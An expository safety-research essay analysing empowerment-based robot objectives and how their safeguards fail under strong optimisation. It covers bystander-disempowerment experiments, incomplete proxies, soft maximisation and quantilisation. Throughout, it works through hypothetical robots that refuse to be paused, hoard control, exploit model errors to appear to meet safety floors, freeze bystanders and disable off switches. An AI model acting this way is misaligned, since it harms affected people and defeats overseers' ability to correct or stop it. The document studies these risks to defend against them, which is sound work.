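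The robot has no use for its 30 switches in this version, so it leaves them alone. But in a variant, each new box becomes available only after the robot flips the leftover switches from the previous one. So it flips them, changing three aspects of the world per box without knowing what the person would have wanted.

Letting the robot explain the labels helps only if it has time. Suppose opening a box and handing over two switches takes three steps, while explaining and handing over one of the others takes five. As long as boxes remain, opening the next one empowers the person faster. After the tenth and last box, the robot's best option is to explain the remaining 30 switches. If there is always another box, as there may always be another scientific question, the robot might never explain them.

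Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem when the robot's growing power goes together with growing human power and disempowers nobody. There is a good case for their view. The person has 20 switches they did not have before. The robot also computes people's capabilities assuming it will follow its own policy, so if it planned to use its 30 switches against them, their measured power would fall. Heitzig and Potham add that this inequality, like the robot's refusal to be paused, occurs only when it increases human power as measured by their formula.

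The objection is that this reassurance holds only if the robot keeps following that policy and the formula measures the right thing. Thirty switches would be just as useful to someone who stole the robot, or to the robot itself if a fault changed its objective. People who controlled half of the switches would be better able to resist than people who controlled two-fifths, even if the total were smaller. The robot's control is harmless while the objective works as intended, but the more the robot controls, the more damage a failure could do.

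Heitzig and Potham's own formula can take this into account. Suppose the robot's help raises a person's power from 10 bits to 20, but also gives the robot enough control to reduce it to 0 bits if the robot became corrupted. If the robot assumes that it can't be corrupted, it accepts the extra control. If it assumes a 1% chance of corruption, then with $\xi = \eta = 1$ the average shortfall is about 0.01, which is as bad as the person having 6.6 bits for certain. The robot should then leave the person with 10 bits and remain less powerful itself. Under the formula, accepting the extra control is better only if the chance of corruption is below about one in a thousand.

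The 2026 paper proposes building such a chance into the robot's world model. The designer adds a "robot corrupted" flag, sets some probability that the robot becomes permanently corrupt, and assumes that a corrupt robot works to reduce human power. This should make the robot less likely to take any control that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, even if it would take that control to help people. The result depends heavily on the probability, which nobody knows how to measure. In this example, the robot takes the control if the designer enters one in ten thousand but declines it at one in a hundred.

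## Whether the safeguards hold under strong optimisation

A robot optimises strongly when it compares very many plans, using a good world model and a long horizon, and almost always takes the one that scores highest. Some safeguards fail under strong optimisation even if the robot measures people's power perfectly. A robot that maximises a weighted sum of its own power and people's will sacrifice people's power once it has enough to gain. If the robot may reduce people's power slightly at each step, the losses add up over many steps. A robot that aims only to increase people's power may deceive them to do so. With perfect measurement, giving people's power strict priority over the robot's still works however capable the robot is, and so does setting a minimum level for people's power, provided the robot is able to meet it.

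Strict priority and floors act on the robot's estimate of how much power people have, which may be wrong. The harder the robot searches for a plan, the more likely it is to find one for which that estimate is badly wrong.

### Where the measurement goes wrong

A robot may count the wrong people, for example by leaving out everyone but its owner. Heitzig and Potham expect problems over who counts as human when such a system operates on a very large scale. The robot may also count the wrong options. If the only goals it considers are places where a person could stand, it can switch off the person's heating without lowering their score.

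The robot's model of people can also be wrong. If the model assumes that everyone knows where the emergency exit is, the robot overestimates their power by counting an exit that nobody could find in the dark. Finally, the robot may not look far enough ahead. Suppose it computes human power over ten steps and its own empowerment over fifty. A door that locks people out after the eleventh step then doesn't reduce their calculated power, but the robot's own score includes most of what it gains from having the room to itself.

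Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training the world model, choosing its level of detail or choosing the possible goals could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. A robot with such a model would overestimate what people can do and see little need to help them.

### An assistant and a bystander

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a person who is left out of the robot's objective. They simulated 5-by-5 grids containing walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander, and an assistant that learned to help the user. The user and the bystander each planned a path to a goal square, earned a point for reaching it, and then got a new goal. Neither could walk through a box.

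The researchers gave the assistant one of two objectives. The first rewarded it for the user's empowerment. The second, called goal inference, rewarded it for helping the user reach the goal it had inferred. Neither objective included the bystander.

Yang and colleagues measured "effective empowerment", the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later position, without choosing the most favourable distribution over actions as channel capacity does. For each possible first move, their program repeatedly simulated three steps in which every move was random except the agent's first. It then calculated how much information the first move gave about the agent's final position.

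The researchers added up the bystander's empowerment over episodes of 50 steps, with later steps discounted. They say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if this total is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and these are the shares in which the bystander was disempowered:

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
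|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Across both objectives, the share ranges from 27% to 96%. For the assistants that maximised human empowerment, it ranges from 27% to 56%.

Yang and colleagues examined the layouts with the most disempowerment to see how the harm came about. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes moved boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap out of them and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere, but left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

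The assistants that could freeze the bystander behaved very differently under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. They think the empowerment maximiser had less reason to do this because its calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random. If so, a simplification in the model protected the bystander. An assistant that predicted the effects of freezing more accurately might calculate that freezing the bystander would raise the user's empowerment, just as locking a person out of a valve raises a robot's.

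The definition of disempowerment counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that made no difference on average could appear to disempower the bystander in about half the layouts by chance. The 43% and 49% are therefore weak evidence of harm by themselves, though chance can't explain the 96%. The comparison is with an assistant acting at random, which sometimes freezes the bystander. An assistant that never did so could leave the bystander better off than in the comparison, which may partly explain the 27%. The program that generated the layouts also chose starting positions where boxes could trap the user, so the percentages don't measure how often disempowerment would occur in an ordinary building.

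Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Suppose that, after discounting, an assistant takes five more actions that help the user but harm the bystander than the random assistant does. If each of these actions reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, the total loss is at least 1 bit. The bystander is then worse off overall unless the assistant's other effects restore at least that much. The result is little more than a sum of gains and losses, but it explains why two assistants in the same layout can have such different effects.

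In a further test with 110 layouts, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. The researchers add that with several bystanders, the assistant would have to know what actions each of them could take, which may be unrealistic.

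The study is good evidence that a human-empowerment term can leave out people in the same room. It doesn't test a self-empowerment term, because none of the assistants was rewarded for having options of its own. Such a term could change the results in either direction. It might make the assistant leave the narrow gap, where it had few moves, but it could also give the assistant its own reason to freeze a bystander who kept getting in its way. The study also varied what the assistants could do, but not how hard they searched for the best plan.

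### Choosing the plan with the luckiest error

No plan's score included the bystander's empowerment. Other errors vary from plan to plan, and a robot that picks the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one whose error raised its score.

Suppose that $N$ plans would all leave a person with the same power. The robot's estimate for each plan has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. An estimate for a plan chosen at random is right on average, but the highest of the $N$ estimates is not:

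| Plans compared | Expected overestimate, in standard deviations | Expected overestimate, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The robot can overestimate its chosen plan even if it is unbiased and honest. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, $N$, and averages at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations.

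This selection does not necessarily make people worse off. In the example all the plans are equally good, so the person loses nothing whichever one the robot chooses. If the plans' true effects are also normally distributed, with the same spread as the errors, then on average half of the best plan's apparent advantage is real. Searching a million plans would still find a better one than searching a hundred, although the robot would overestimate how good it is.

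A wider search is more likely to find large errors, which are more dangerous than small ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related problem. It argues that a large and rich enough space of plans is bound to contain some that work against the purpose of the search, and that this is hard to observe when optimisation is weak. A designer who tests a robot that compares a hundred plans may therefore learn little about one that compares a million.

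### Plans that only appear to meet the floor

Selection on error becomes harmful when the robot benefits from plans that leave people with less. In the fuel example, the floor of 4 bits guarantees the person 15 of the 98 units. Suppose the robot considers many plans that leave the person 15 units, and many that leave 7, 3 or 1, and its estimates of the person's power have the same error as before. It chooses the plan that maximises its own empowerment among those that seem to meet the floor.

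A plan that leaves the person 7 units really gives them 3 bits, so the robot must overestimate their power by a full bit, or two standard deviations, before the plan passes. That happens to about 2.3% of such plans. The robot needs only one of them:

| Person's real power | Chance that at least one plan passes, with 100 plans at this level | With 1,000,000 plans at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits (7 units) | 90% | Almost 100% |
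| 2 bits (3 units) | 0.3% | Almost 100% |
| 1 bit (1 unit) | Almost 0% | 0.1% |

The robot that compares a hundred plans at each level will therefore usually leave the person with 3 bits, and the one that compares a million will usually leave them with 2. Both appear to respect a floor of 4 bits. Going from 83 units of fuel to 91 adds only 0.13 bits to the robot's own empowerment, but a strict maximiser will choose a plan for any gain.

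A self-empowerment term can lead the robot to exploit errors in its model. Suppose the model wrongly assumes that the person can reach a high shelf. The robot can put nearly all the fuel there, where it can use the fuel and the person can't, without lowering its estimate of the person's power. A robot without a self-empowerment term might put the fuel there by accident, but a robot with one has a reason to prefer the shelf to the garage floor.

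Raising the floor gives some protection, but the margin has to grow as the robot searches more plans. If it searched a million plans that would each leave the person just under 4 bits, the designer would have to raise the floor from 4 bits to about 6.8 to keep the chance that any of them passes to less than 1%. Even with all 98 units, the person would have only 6.63 bits, so no plan that the robot estimated correctly would be allowed.

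The same errors affect the other safeguards differently. Under strict priority, the robot picks the plan with the highest estimated human power, and its own empowerment almost never affects the choice. It will still overestimate how much power people have, but it has no reason to prefer plans that leave them with less. The same is true of a robot without a self-empowerment term.

A ceiling also weakens the incentive to exploit errors in the measure of human power. If the robot gets no reward beyond 4 bits, it needs only 15 units of fuel at $k = 1$ and gains nothing from a false plan that gives it 91. It could still gain from a false plan that made its 15 units more secure, for example by keeping people away from the fuel.

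### When the objective omits something people value

A robot can also measure everything in its objective correctly and do harm because the objective is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this by describing the world with $L$ attributes, such as health or free time, all of which a person values. The robot maximises a simpler objective, called a proxy, that mentions only some of them. Their model makes these assumptions:

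- More of any attribute is better for the person, and more of any mentioned attribute raises the proxy.
- Resources are limited and every attribute uses some, so lowering one attribute always makes room to raise another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot changes the world gradually and eventually gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score.

They first prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the robot would not yet have settled.

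Their main theorem states when this must be bad for the person. Let $U(s)$ be the person's utility in state $s$ and let $C(s) \le 0$ mean that the state is affordable. The condition is that, for every level $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either unaffordable or worse than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can be arbitrarily costly. Whatever level $u$ one names, optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to it or below, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

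Diminishing returns are one way this condition can arise. In their example, a company recommends content to its users and values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. If its recommendation system optimises only the first two, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. They found the same eventual fall whichever two attributes the system optimised.

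Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the first result but finds two problems with the main theorem. The first is that an attribute may not be able to fall far enough to do harm. He gives an example with two attributes, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can be negative. The person's utility is $x+y$, the resource limit is $2^x+2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. The robot ends with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each attribute, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each, even though the robot has removed all of $y$.

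Neth also objects that the condition rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. Empowerment can't fall below 0 bits, so if a person's utility were equal to their empowerment, the main theorem would not apply, even though a robot could still harm them by reducing it to zero.

He proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance". It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, optimising the proxy must eventually leave the person worse off than at the start. It holds when the example starts with 3 of each attribute and fails when it starts with 2. The condition also works for measures that can't fall below zero.

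Neth also points out that the proof of the first result doesn't require people to value the attributes the proxy mentions. One of those attributes can therefore be the robot's own empowerment. Suppose a robot's objective includes its own empowerment and a person's freedom of movement, but not the person's ability to heat the house. If the robot can use the heating fuel to increase its empowerment or the person's freedom of movement, the person ends up with no heating. If the floor covers only movement, it doesn't prevent this.

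The first result depends heavily on the assumption that everything competes for the same resources. A robot with no use for someone's photographs has no reason to destroy them just because its objective omits them. The theory also describes where optimisation eventually leads, but not how soon it gets there. A weak robot might never get past the stage where the proxy and the person's utility rise together.

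Neth cites 2023 experiments outside these small models, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained systems against a simplified model of the desired reward and saw similar curves. This supports the general worry about proxies, but it is indirect evidence about robots that pursue empowerment.

One remedy requires the robot to hold constant everything its objective doesn't mention, so that any gain on a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. Another lets the person change the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing, the proxy covers what the person currently cares about most, and the robot doesn't change the world too much within any interval. A strongly optimising robot may well fail to meet the last condition.

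The second remedy also relies on the robot letting people intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to adjust its objective, and Neth's suggestion to stop optimising when things get worse requires a working off switch. A self-empowerment term gives the robot a reason to interfere with both the adjustments and the off switch. Neth notes that even if the robot allows intervention, the damage may be delayed, or people may be unable to tell what caused it.

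### Taking the best-scoring action less often

If the trouble comes from always taking the highest-scoring plan, a designer might make the robot less strict. Heitzig and Potham use soft maximisation, in which the probability of an action is proportional to

$$2^{\beta Q}.$$

$Q$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that the robot expects after an action, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the robot favours actions with higher $Q$. If one action's $Q$ is one bit higher than another's, the robot is twice as likely to choose it at $\beta = 1$ and 1,024 times as likely at $\beta = 10$. Heitzig and Potham describe the choice of $\beta$ as a trade-off. A low value makes the robot take more actions that it predicts will disempower people, while a high value exposes people to actions that only seem empowering.

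Soft maximisation reduces the robot's tendency to choose plans whose value it has overestimated. With many equally good plans and normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the robot overestimates the chosen plan by about $\beta\sigma^2\ln 2$ on average. At $\sigma = 0.5$ bits and $\beta = 1$, that is 0.17 bits, even if it compares a million plans. A strict maximiser comparing the same plans would overestimate by 2.4 bits. But raising $\beta$ to 10 increases the soft maximiser's overestimate to 1.7 bits.

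The drawback is that the robot sometimes chooses an action it rates as worse. When two actions differ by one bit, it picks the worse one a third of the time at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 10$, the rate falls to one in 1,025, but over 1,000 such choices there is still a 62% chance that it picks the worse action at least once. A single such choice may do lasting harm if the action is irreversible.

The number of bad options matters too. Suppose one good plan has a 10-bit advantage over each of a million poor ones. At $\beta = 1$, the robot is 1,024 times as likely to choose the good plan as any particular poor one, but there are so many poor plans that it chooses the good one only about 0.1% of the time. At $\beta = 2$, it chooses the good plan about half the time, and at $\beta = 3$ almost always. A robot with more plans to choose from needs a higher $\beta$ to be useful, which makes it more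 like a strict maximiser. Heitzig and Potham's robot chooses single actions instead of whole plans, so it has fewer options at a time, but it has to choose again at every step.

A single large error can also defeat the rule. If the robot wrongly models a person as controlling 30 independent switches, it overestimates their power by 30 bits. Among a million otherwise equal plans, a soft maximiser with $\beta = 1$ chooses the one with this error about 99.9% of the time, because the error multiplies that plan's weight by $2^{30}$, or about a billion.

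Adding a self-empowerment term under a floor on the person's empowerment makes the robot's capability matter again. In the fuel example, about half the plans that really leave the person 4 bits pass the floor, compared with 2.3% of those that leave 3. Suppose there are equally many plans of each kind, and the robot softly maximises its own empowerment among those that pass. At $\beta = 1$ and $k = 1$, it is about 20 times as likely to leave the person 4 bits as 3. If the robot uses fuel ten times as well, so that $k = 10$, and the designer sets $\beta = 10$, it is about 400 times as likely to leave the person 3 bits as 4. Multiplying the robot's gain by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so a safe setting may become unsafe after an upgrade.

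### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation, a rule for choosing plans that doesn't give a plan extra probability for an enormous score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it as a safer alternative to maximising. The designer supplies a fraction $q$ and a base distribution over plans, such as those human helpers typically carry out. *When to use quantilization* defines a $q$-quantiliser as a system that ranks the plans by expected score and picks at random from the top $q$ of the distribution. At $q = 0.1$, it picks from the best-scoring tenth.

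A quantiliser makes no plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the harm that the score leaves out is never negative, the expected total of that harm is therefore also at most $1/q$ times its value under the base distribution. A 0.1-quantiliser, for example, causes at most ten times as much of this harm in expectation as the human helpers do. If the plan with the 30-bit error is one of a million equally likely plans, the 0.1-quantiliser picks it with probability one in 100,000, whereas the soft maximiser almost always picks it.

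For the same reason, the rule would pick a uniquely excellent plan only once in 100,000 choices. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that quantilisation gives better guarantees than the alternatives when the demonstrations are good enough and the proxy overestimates performance. If the proxy underestimates performance, either imitating the demonstrations or fully optimising gives the better guarantee.

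The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* assumes that teachers may forget some possible failures when they write the reward, but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This assumption could easily fail for effects on bystanders. If human helpers block someone's way in 5% of their plans and the score ignores it, a 0.1-quantiliser may do so in up to 50% of its own.

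A self-empowerment term can raise a quantiliser's risk to the maximum its bound allows. Suppose 2% of the plans in the base distribution disable the robot's off switch, and the gain in empowerment puts all of them at the top of the ranking. At $q = 0.1$, the robot disables the switch 20% of the time. At $q = 0.04$ it does so half the time, and at $q = 0.02$ always. *Embedded Agency* warns that accepting more risk, here by lowering $q$, can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Turner's extended power-seeking results also cover quantilisers with a uniform base distribution, so quantilising does not by itself remove the tendency to seek power.

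Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers can behave poorly in repeated games. If the robot quantilises separately at each of ten steps with $q = 0.1$, a particular ten-step sequence can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A sequence that human helpers would almost never carry out, such as opening a panel, cutting a cable and closing the panel again, could then become common. Quantilising once over whole plans avoids this, but the robot then can't choose a new plan when circumstances change.

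*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself or builds another agent. If building a strict maximiser is among its top-scoring plans, the robot is as likely to choose that plan as any other top-scoring plan with the same probability under the base distribution.
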